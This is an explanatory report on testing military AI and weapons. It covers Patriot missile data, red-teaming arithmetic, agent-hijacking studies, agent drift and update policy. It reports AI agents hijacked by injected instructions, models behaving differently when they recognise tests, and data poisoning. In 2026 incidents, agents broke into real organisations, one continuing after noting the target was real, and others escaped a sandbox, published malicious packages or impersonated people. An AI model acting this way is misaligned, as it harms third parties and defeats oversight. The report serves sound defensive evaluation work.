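Iraq's missile was longer and faster than the Soviet missile the Patriot's designers had prepared for. It travelled at about 2 to 2.2 kilometres a second, compared with 1.6 to 1.8. The Army and Raytheon changed the software to deal with the extra speed in less than a week. But Iraq's missile also tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere, surrounding its warhead with debris that worked much like decoys, apparently without anyone in Iraq intending it. The House committee found that crews fired at least 45 per cent of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

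The fiercest dispute was over television footage. George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT examined news videos of the engagements and found no destroyed warheads. A Scud moving at 2 kilometres a second covers about 70 metres between one video frame and the next, while a Patriot had to explode within 5 to 10 metres to destroy it. Video therefore cannot confirm a hit, but it can reveal a large miss. Lewis and Postol counted a clear miss only when the gap on video between explosion and warhead was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames, or about 210 metres. The Scud could have moved up to 70 metres between the explosion and the first frame that showed it, so the true gap was at least about 140 metres.

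Experts told GAO (1992) that the videos were unreliable, partly because they lacked depth and had poor image quality. Sullivan and colleagues later reviewed the technical objections and found most of them unconvincing, although one of the six had reservations about whether the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. They also compared the at least 26 failures that Lewis and Postol had counted in the engagements visible on video with the 18 the Army acknowledged for the whole war. The two counts contradict each other even if every engagement missing from the videos was a success.

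A Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track or intercept an incoming Scud because of a software error that grew the longer the system ran. By then the battery had been running for more than 100 hours and was searching the wrong part of the sky. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Army officials had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks before the failure. A short test would probably have missed the error, so a realistic test has to include at least some runs that last as long as real use does.

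The Israelis had that data because they had attached recorders to some of their Patriots. American crews did not routinely record engagements, apparently because they feared that the recorders would cause malfunctions. An Army general told Congress that this had been a war and not a test range, which is a fair reason for having poor data but doesn't justify a precise success rate. The Army office that managed the Patriot had produced the official assessments with Raytheon's help, and Sullivan and colleagues concluded that a weapon's managers and maker should never be the only people who study how it performed.

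### What combat use can prove

Combat is more realistic than any test range, and sellers will mention it if their product has been used in war. But other weapons besides the Patriot had combat records that looked worse on inspection. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold* cited classified Pentagon reports suggesting that the F-117 had hit its targets about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the advertised 90 per cent.

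The same problem is worse for AI products, because they often advise people instead of hitting anything themselves. Suppose a company reports that its program found 1,000 buildings that a force then struck as military targets. The buyer doesn't know how many were military targets, and a strike destroys much of the evidence. The buyer also doesn't know how many the force's own analysts would have found without the program, or how much longer they would have taken.

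Missed targets are even harder to count. If the program examined 100,000 buildings and flagged 1,000, someone has to check a sample of the other 99,000. If 300 random checks found no missed targets, the earlier rule for clean trials would suggest that fewer than one in 100 unflagged buildings was a target. There could still be almost 990 missed targets, nearly as many as the buildings the program flagged.

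Operators also choose when to rely on a program. If they use it on clear days but study the video themselves in fog, its combat record will mostly cover clear days. Anyone who cites a product's use in Iran in 2026 as proof that it works should be able to say how often operators used it there, how often it was wrong, and what they would have done without it, none of which can be worked out from the total number of targets struck.

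Better records would turn combat use into strong evidence.

| Record | What a buyer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every occasion on which the program ran, with its version, settings and conditions | How often operators used it, and when they avoided it |
| Every suggestion, including those that operators rejected | The full number from which to calculate an error rate |
| The operator's own judgement, written down before seeing the suggestion | What the program added |
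| Later checks on a random sample of suggestions, by people outside the unit and the company | How many suggestions were right |
| The same checks on cases that the program passed over | How many targets it missed |
| Results from similar units or shifts that worked without it | Whether it improved on present practice |

The last record is the hardest to get, because a commander will not want to withhold a tool that might save lives. But new equipment is usually scarce at first, so some units have to go without it. If a headquarters drew lots to decide which units got it first, the comparison would require almost nothing extra. Much of the rest is software logging, which is far easier now than it was for a Patriot crew in 1991. Establishing afterwards what was really there is still hard. For that, Sullivan and colleagues suggested attaching technical staff to new weapons solely to collect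 data, because soldiers in combat have no time to do it.

### When a model recognises the test

Records of ordinary use also help because a language model can detect signs that it is in a test, such as invented names, a network with too few files, or a question that looks like an exam, and may then behave differently from how it would at work. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the Patriot's testers never had to deal with it. It doesn't require a plan to deceive, since training may have taught the model one pattern of behaviour for exercises and another for everything else.

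Suppose an agent is forbidden to open certain files. It opens them in 1 per cent of runs when it treats the situation as a test, and in 10 per cent when it treats the situation as real. If it recognises the test in four runs out of five, the testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. In service, where it always treats the situation as real, the rate will be 10 per cent.

A test can also make an agent look more reckless than it would be in use, because an agent that treats a task as a game may take risks that it would not take with a real network. It could also mistake a real emergency for an exercise, which might be the more dangerous mistake in a military headquarters.

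Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same task in two forms, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from records of real work. If the results differ, the test scores may not predict how the model will behave in service. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Testers can also run the product alongside the people doing the real job, on live data, without letting its answers reach anyone. The model then gets exactly the input it would get in service, but this method can't fully test an agent that is meant to take actions.

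Staff commonly label military exercise messages so that nobody mistakes a simulated attack for a real one. A language model that reads those messages also reads the label, so it can tell that it is in an exercise. Removing the label for everyone would be reckless, especially in a nuclear headquarters. Testers could instead keep it on the officers' screens and remove it from the model's copy, provided the model runs on a separate network and cannot send anything out.

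## Red-teaming: what an adversarial test can and cannot show

Most of the tests described so far estimate how often a product works under given conditions. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make it fail. Suppose the drone gun hits 78 drones out of 100 on the range, and a red team then finds that it hits only 10 per cent of those that fly in low with the sun behind them. The 78 per cent figure is still correct for the mix of approaches on the range. But an enemy who learns of the weakness will fly every drone that way, and the gun will then hit only about 10 per cent.

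One discovery like this proves that a weakness exists. If the team finds nothing, the gun may be sound, or the team may have run out of time or ideas. A vendor's report that a red team "found no critical weaknesses" is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know how hard the team tried.

### No successes in 50 attempts

If a red team attacks a language model 50 times and never succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, by the earlier rule for clean trials. At that rate, an attacker who made 12 independent attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. This limit applies only to attackers like those on the red team. If the team took its 50 attacks from a public list, the result puts no limit on how often a new attack would work.

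The rarer the failure a buyer is worried about, the weaker a clean result is as evidence against it. A product that never fails is certain to get through 50 attempts without a failure, while one that fails 6 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 22 chance. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the perfect product over the other by about 22. If the other product fails only once in 10,000 attempts, a clean result multiplies the odds by just 1.005.

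Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief. For common failures, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure. Kaur checked eight sets of AI tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The paper is a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, and such vendors sell testing, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

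### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed test repeats previously collected attacks, while an adaptive attacker studies the product and designs attacks for it. CAISI, the American government's AI laboratory, measured the difference in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which it published in January 2025 and updated that December.

The researchers tested an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a public test kit from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. In each trial the agent had an ordinary task, but the emails or files it read contained an attacker's instruction to do something else. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

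The strongest attack already in the kit worked 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which worked 81 per cent of the time. The team developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on office tasks it had held back, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the practice cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

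The model is now two years old, so the 81 per cent figure does not tell a buyer how current products would perform. But the model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, and a buyer who saw only the 11 per cent figure could have concluded that the developer had nearly solved the problem.

CAISI also took five of the attackers' tasks and tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had a 57 per cent chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they could do. Sending a harmless email to a stranger is a nuisance, but running a malicious program may give the attacker control of the whole computer. A buyer therefore needs results for each task as well as the average.

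CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so knowing whether a model had ever been broken would not have helped a buyer choose among them. This fits Kaur's argument that a red team's value depends on whether it can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, rather than on how often it succeeds. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models also tended to beat the weaker ones, but not the reverse, so it is easier for a product to survive attacks designed for a weaker model.

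### What a usable report contains

The table lists what a red team should report. The invented example is the language model at the air-defence headquarters, which reads flight plans that outsiders file.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the model leave an unidentified aircraft out of its summary |
| Knowledge | The team knows which model it is but has not seen its instructions |
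| Access | The team can file flight plans but cannot enter the headquarters' network |
| Time and budget | Four people for two weeks, at a cost of $60,000 |
| Number of attempts | 400, spread over 20 scenarios |
| Success criterion | The aircraft is missing from the summary and the duty officer does not notice within five minutes |
| Adaptation | The team saw each summary and could change its next attempt |
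| Retest | After the company's fix, the team repeated its successful attacks and spent another week looking for new ones |

Without these details, two teams can describe the same weakness with very different numbers. If an attack works on 20 per cent of attempts, a team that counts attempts will report 20 per cent. A team that allows ten attempts at each target and counts the targets where at least one succeeds will report about 89 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes treating a success rate as an estimate tied to an explicit threat model, meaning a description of the attacks the product is likely to face. It also reports that Anthropic has called red-teaming a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests. Much red-teaming is still worth paying for as a qualitative method, provided nobody reports its results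 as a percentage.

A threat model also helps a team choose what to attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model and ignoring easier ways to achieve the same result. For example, an enemy who can jam the headquarters' radar doesn't need to trick its language model. This is why the success criterion in the table includes the duty officer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar criticism and advises AI red teams to learn from network security, which has decades of experience in testing and reporting.

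The Pentagon has rules of this kind for the teams that attack its own networks. Under DoD's (2024) instruction on cyber red teams, the National Security Agency certifies each team and US Cyber Command accredits it. The team must describe in detail the weaknesses it found, its methods and any effect on the mission. The organisation it attacked must then plan how and when to fix each weakness, and officials track the fixes until the problems are resolved. An AI vendor's retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones, because a fix may block only the versions of an attack that the vendor has seen.

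### Four kinds of attack

DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing military AI, tells testers to include attacks on the AI itself when assessing whether a system can survive in combat. The December 2024 version did not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, but the department promised to extend it once test procedures had matured. The Debrief reports that DARPA has launched a programme called SABER to establish red-teaming for AI-enabled defence systems, because the ability to assess systems already in use is still limited. In the meantime, a buyer can ask for tests of at least four kinds of attack.

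Deceiving sensors is the oldest kind of attack. An enemy uses paint, decoys or false signals to change what the sensor detects, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The red team should be able to watch the classifier's output while adjusting its disguise, and should test the disguise on real objects outdoors, because a trick that works on a stored image may fail when the camera moves, or the reverse.

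CAISI tested attacks that place hostile instructions in text an agent retrieves. These attacks work because a language model usually receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to read as one combined input, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Some developers limit the damage by giving an agent only the permissions it needs, a practice mentioned in a Federal Register notice (2026). The red team therefore has to attack the agent while it has the permissions it will have in service. Hijacking an agent that can only read files may distort a summary, but the same attack on an agent that can disconnect computers from a network could shut down a headquarters.

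Tampered training data is much harder to find from outside. An attacker might add pictures to the training set that teach a classifier to ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. The classifier would then perform normally on every test picture without the marking, and a red team that did not know the marking would have to guess it. A more practical test is for the team to plant altered examples in a copy of the training data and see whether the company's checks find them. The team needs access to the data to do this, and the buyer has to secure that access in the contract.

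Compromised suppliers can affect every part of a product. A vendor may depend on another company's model, free software from public registries, contractors who label data, and a server that delivers updates. Someone who controls one of these can change the product without accessing the buyer's network. The red team can test the vendor's defences by putting a harmless altered component into a copy of the delivery process and recording whether anyone notices the component before it runs.

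### When a test reaches real organisations

In 2026, several tests of AI agents' hacking ability led to real break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional network to retrieve hidden information. They were told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

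In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

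Testers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In these incidents, the models mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5's reasoning considered whether it was on the real internet but rejected the possibility, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test's set-up than of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers want. That description is reasonable for the runs in which the model never identified its target as real, but less convincing for the four in which Opus 4.7 did so and carried on.

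Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Its model Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's systems after "a misconfiguration by Irregular" gave it internet access, according to a Meta spokesperson quoted by CNN and cited in Willison (2026). Irregular had also run the environment in a separate incident involving an OpenAI model, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*. Irregular said that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open, in a statement reported in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software. Irregular's distinction is accurate, but the models still entered other companies' systems. Three developers rely on Irregular for testing, so a mistake in its set-up could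 affect all of them.

In OpenAI's best-known incident, its agents actually escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service for downloading software, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The table follows the timeline in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs have reached the internet through the download service, and around this time an internal team notices forbidden access |
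| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service and switch it off |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
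| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack, tell Hugging Face and stop the test |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in one of its tests and recorded 19 actions it had not sanctioned, ComplexDiscovery reports. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the people who maintain a piece of open-source software. The institute said that the attempts failed, that it found no resulting harm, and that no model had escaped. A test that is meant to be connected to the internet needs tighter limits on what agents may do with that connection, rather than better isolation.

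The developers had switched off many of their usual safeguards in these tests because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI says its own would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. These are also vendor claims, and a buyer could test them by replaying the recorded actions, in a sealed environment, against the safeguards it will actually get.

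### What to demand of a test range

The buyer should have someone other than the range's builder check its isolation. That person should try to reach the outside world from every machine before the model is switched on, and again after each change. A written statement that there is no internet access is not enough, as the Claude incidents showed. A single permitted connection can also become a way out, as OpenAI's download service did. Military testers can often disconnect the range physically and load all the software beforehand. This makes the test less realistic, since an agent that would normally search the internet has to use a stored copy. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Testers should write such instructions, but should not use them as a substitute for isolating the range.

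Logs are useful only if someone checks them in time. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not find it until 24 July. Spot checks would hardly have helped, because a random sample of 1,000 transcripts had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six runs. Software has to search every log during the test, and the range's operators should store the logs where the agent cannot alter them.

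On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's staff had the information they needed to stop their test. A buyer should insist on a named person who has the power to stop a test and does not report to the team that wants the results. The rules for stopping should also be set before the test starts. If any contact with a system outside the agreed list halts the run automatically, nobody has to decide at night whether an alert is serious.

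The contract should oblige the tester to notify the buyer and anyone whose systems the agent has reached, within a fixed time. Anthropic told its testing partner and the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the two it managed to contact had not noticed anything. Some people have to know in advance about a test on live military networks. DoD relies on "trusted agents", insiders who keep a red team's plans secret but help commanders tell its activity from a real attack. In a nuclear headquarters, mistaking a test for an enemy's attempt to disable the warning network could be more dangerous than any weakness the test was meant to find.

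If something goes wrong, the buyer also needs the right to an outside investigation of the whole period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' behaviour, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Those dates include the attack but not the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

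## Systems that change after the test

Even a well-run test on a sealed range covers only the system as it was that day. By the time ordinary users rely on an AI product, its maker or users may have altered it, and an agent can also change through its own work. The table illustrates five kinds of change, using the language model at the air-defence headquarters as the example.

| What changes | Example | New version number? |
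|---|---|---|
| Model | The company replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3 | Yes |
| Instructions | The company tells the model to keep its summaries under 100 words | Often not |
| Tools and data | Staff connect a feed of ship positions | No |
| Memory | After 200 night shifts, the model has stored a note that odd echoes on the northern radar are usually birds | No |
| Mission | Officers start using the model for cruise missiles as well as aircraft | No |

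A headquarters that retests only when the company announces a new version will catch the first change and probably miss the others. Even a new model can be easy to overlook when the product keeps its name. Any tests of the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's models, for example, lost much of their value when the Pentagon replaced those models.

### A claim, its evidence and the argument between them

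An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. Here is a small invented one for the air-defence model.

- **Claim:** in service, the model leaves an unidentified aircraft out of fewer than one summary in 100.
- **Evidence:** in March, testers ran 300 scenarios and the model left out no aircraft. By the earlier rule for clean trials, that is just enough.
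- **Argument:** the scenarios resemble real night shifts, and the model on duty behaves like the model in the test.

By October the model has stored its note about birds, and one night it leaves out a small drone that appeared on the northern radar. The claim still matches what the headquarters needs, and the March results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim because the model no longer behaves as it did in the test. An inspector who checked the paperwork would find a clear claim, a good test and the right version number, and might never ask about the model's memory.

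### Eight assumptions

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that this gap is the main problem with testing military agents. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 test practices, such as methods, metrics and required procedures. They also interviewed a dozen people who work in military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy. They used the descriptions of the methods to work out what testers have to assume about a system for the test results to be meaningful.

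One paper identifies eight assumptions in four groups. Specifiability means testers can describe the system well enough in advance to choose test cases. Stability means the description stays true. Composability means evidence about the parts carries over to the whole, and supervisability means a person can control the system. The paper concludes that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

| Group | What testers assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
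|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort the system's behaviour into types and test a sample of each | It invents new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | Its connections to tools and databases are settled before it enters service | It can gain tools or helper agents later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of an unchanging process | A small difference early in a run affects every later step |
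| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes with no declared change |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no tester has seen |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | It may do more, and faster, than the operator can follow |

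One command scenario shows why sorting behaviour into types can fail. An agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. It suggests moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and reassigning the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Testers would probably file both under "reassign a unit" and try a few examples. If one proposal in 200 were as dangerous as removing the screen, a random sample of 20 would miss every dangerous one about 90 per cent of the time. Testers could create a separate type for proposals that expose an attack, but they would have to think of it first, and the agent can combine units, places and times in far more ways than anyone can list.

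In another scenario, an agent with memory serves a group of warships, combining radar, sonar and allied reports into one picture of the surrounding sea. Each watch passes this picture to the next, including the agent's own inferences, which the agent does not distinguish from observations. In an invented example, the agent might lose track of a vessel at 2 a.m. and infer that it was a fishing boat going home. The officer who takes over at 4 a.m. sees "fishing boat" listed alongside vessels that somebody has identified. By the following watch, the agent may be pointing its sensors elsewhere because of that guess. Nobody has changed the software, so no rule requires a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the system that passed the test, but the navy bought the agent partly for its memory.

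The composability problem has some experimental support. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for either model alone. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the result does not show how often this would happen in a headquarters.

The study includes no experiments on agents. It infers the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, and it relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Its interviewees came through personal contacts. It does not assess whether testers can restore supervisability, because that depends on research into human operators that it did not review.

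The conclusion that agents weaken all eight assumptions also depends on what counts as an agent. The paper defines agents by seven properties, including lasting memory, a growing set of tools and the ability to delegate work. A product that has a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory would avoid several of the problems. A buyer that can do without the missing features can therefore make ordinary tests more informative by choosing a less capable agent.

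### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Even if an agent does not change, it is more likely to make an error on a longer task. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
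|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A company could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy for an agent that makes a mistake in nearly two out of five 50-step tasks. To complete 95 per cent of those tasks without a mistake, the agent would have to average no more than about one error in 1,000 steps.

Real errors are not independent, because each step builds on earlier results and some tasks are harder than others. Imagine an agent that never errs when its data feed is good but gets a tenth of its steps wrong when the feed is bad, which happens in one task out of ten. On average, it gets 99 per cent of steps right. It completes about 90 per cent of 50-step tasks without an error, compared with 61 per cent if its errors were independent. But it almost always fails when the feed is bad, so an enemy who can spoil the feed can make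 it fail at will.

Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent corrected half of them, its success rate per step would in effect rise from 99 to 99.5 per cent, and it would complete 78 per cent of the tasks instead of 61 per cent. The 61 per cent figure is a useful warning about long tasks, but buyers need to test an agent on whole jobs to find out how often it finishes them.

Clustered errors can also mislead testers, as they could with the missile-warning classifier. With the agent above, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of 20 runs has a bad feed. If that happened, testers who treated the 1,000 steps as independent trials would conclude that the error rate was below 0.3 per cent, when it is actually 1 per cent.

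### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues found no basis in the public record for a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command". They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim once the methods mature.

A vendor can limit its claim to a specific mission, such as proposing moves for supply units in one theatre. Similarly, developers of driverless cars declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then test a sample of those conditions. This is harder in war because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the declared range.

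A claim can also be about the agent's sequence of actions, not only its final answer. Testers record every tool the agent used and check whether each action was allowed and came in the right order. These records can be too long for people to read, so some testers have another language model judge them. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task, and in other research, rewording a judge's instructions changed its verdicts. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. The researchers consider these judges better suited to picking out runs for people to examine than to certifying a system.

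Enforced constraints are the most promising of the four for preventing dangerous actions. Ordinary software sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any action that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might bar agents from reassigning a screening unit within six hours of a planned attack unless the commander confirms it. That would stop the dangerous proposal in the scenario even if nobody had predicted it. But software can only enforce precise rules, and one like "Do not weaken the main attack" is too vague to check.

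Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's results vary between runs by repeating one task many times with the same model, instructions, tools and starting memory. Without this measurement, a buyer can't tell whether an upgrade has improved anything. Of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, the reported effects of seven were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

### Agent Network

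The Pentagon announced a system of this kind, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with three regional commands, and the contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department said Agent Network would not select or strike targets autonomously, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use.

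The announcement includes a promise of evidence but no test plan, pass marks or results, and none of these appear to have become public since. Classified tests may well exist.

Six weeks earlier, the office's head, Cameron Stanley, had told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Indo-Pacific Command was a co-lead of the project, but he gave no test results for it. He credited Maven, which supplies part of the foundation for Agent Network, and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting targeting times "from days into seconds". He also said that the time to synchronise targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". These may be two different tasks, but he defined neither. He wrote that the question was no longer whether the technology works, but a count of targets struck,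 like other combat records, cannot establish that it does.

Agent Network seems to need most of the eight assumptions to hold at once. It joins agents from several companies, and they read sources whose contents change all the time. Its main safeguard is that commanders make every decision, but this works only as well as they can judge options that arrive in seconds (the section on nuclear command covers the evidence on operators who rely too much on automation). Richard and colleagues did not assess any remedies for this part of the problem, supervisability.

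The department may also struggle to keep track of what it has tested. Stanley counted over 60,000 agents deployed through GenAI.mil, while a department announcement that month mentioned hundreds of thousands, though the two figures may count different things. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official who was not directly involved in Agent Network said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the department wants to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build their own. This could help, because testers could monitor one shared agent more easily than 50 home-made ones.

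### When test results should expire

If a system keeps changing, someone has to decide how long its test results remain reliable. Richard and colleagues recommend defining the conditions under which test evidence expires and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field the system. The table gives examples of what could trigger a new test at the air-defence headquarters.

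| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Six months pass | Repeat the full test, even if nothing seems to have changed |
| The company changes the model | Repeat the full test before officers use the new model |
| Someone edits the instructions or adds a data feed | Repeat the scenarios that the change could affect, plus a random sample of the rest |
| The model's behaviour moves outside its normal range | Restrict the model to a narrower task until someone finds the cause |
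| The mission or the enemy's tactics change | Write new scenarios and test on those |

Six months is an arbitrary figure. An agent that stores new memories every night needs a shorter period than a classifier that nobody has touched. Some small changes need not wait for a long review. In medicine, American regulators have guidance on change-control plans, which authorise a limited range of changes to a device in advance. A buyer could agree to something similar with an AI company, but the contract would have to define which changes count as small.

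The headquarters could keep a frozen copy of the system that passed the test, including its starting memory, and regularly give the copy and the system in use the same sample of live inputs to detect changes in behaviour. In an invented example, staff compare 200 summaries a week. Just after the test, the two systems disagreed on about 4 per cent of cases, or eight a week, because of ordinary variation between runs. Chance alone would produce 15 or more disagreements in fewer than one week in 50, so 24 would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

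They cannot tell from the comparison which system is right, since the model on duty may have learned something useful. To find the cause of the disagreements, they can remove items from a copy of its memory and run the same cases again. If the disagreements disappear when they delete the note about birds, they have found the cause. Deleting the note from the memory of the model on duty may not be enough, because the model may have copied the idea into later summaries or passed it to other agents.

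The frozen copy also guards against slow decline, because it gives testers a fixed point of comparison. Some monitoring software updates its baseline for normal behaviour as it runs, so a system that gets slightly worse each week may never set off an alarm.

The US Army already uses some monitoring of this general kind. During a recent test of NGC2, an Army command system, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Quarantine is a sensible response to an unexplained change, but a buyer would also want to know how often such tools quarantine harmless applications during an operation.

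Army Cyber Command has human teams check its AI agents every day. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that staff retrain agents when necessary and gradually give them more freedom as they prove reliable (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). For now, a human remains involved in all their work. Expanding an agent's freedom gradually is a good way to collect evidence in service, but retraining changes the agent. A retrained agent should therefore lose at least some of its freedom until it has shown again that it is reliable.

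### The case for updating quickly

Freezing the product would keep a test valid, but the Pentagon's leaders object to that. Hegseth said that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. His January 2026 strategy memo requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to ensure that vendors can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

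The objection has some merit. Models have been improving quickly, and a frozen model keeps its known weaknesses while attackers keep learning to exploit them. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the newer Claude model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor. Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that relying on a single model could leave troops with one that had fallen behind, and that the leading company changes every month or even every week. Using several models reduces that risk, but each one adds another configuration to test.

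How long to wait before installing an update depends on how much harm a bad one could do and how soon someone would notice. Suppose the air-defence model writes 1,000 summaries a month and omits an aircraft from 2 per cent of them. Four updates in five reduce that to 1 per cent, but the fifth raises it to 10 per cent, and officers take two months to notice, though a month of testing would catch it. Compared with testing first, installing an update immediately avoids ten omissions if the update is good and causes 160 more if it is bad. Weighted by how often each happens, that averages eight omissions avoided against 32 added per update, so the headquarters should test first.

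With good monitoring, updating at once becomes the better choice. If staff notice the bad update within three days and go back to the old version, it causes only about eight extra omissions, an average loss of 1.6. A headquarters that wants new models quickly therefore has a strong reason to pay for monitoring and for keeping the old version ready to restore.

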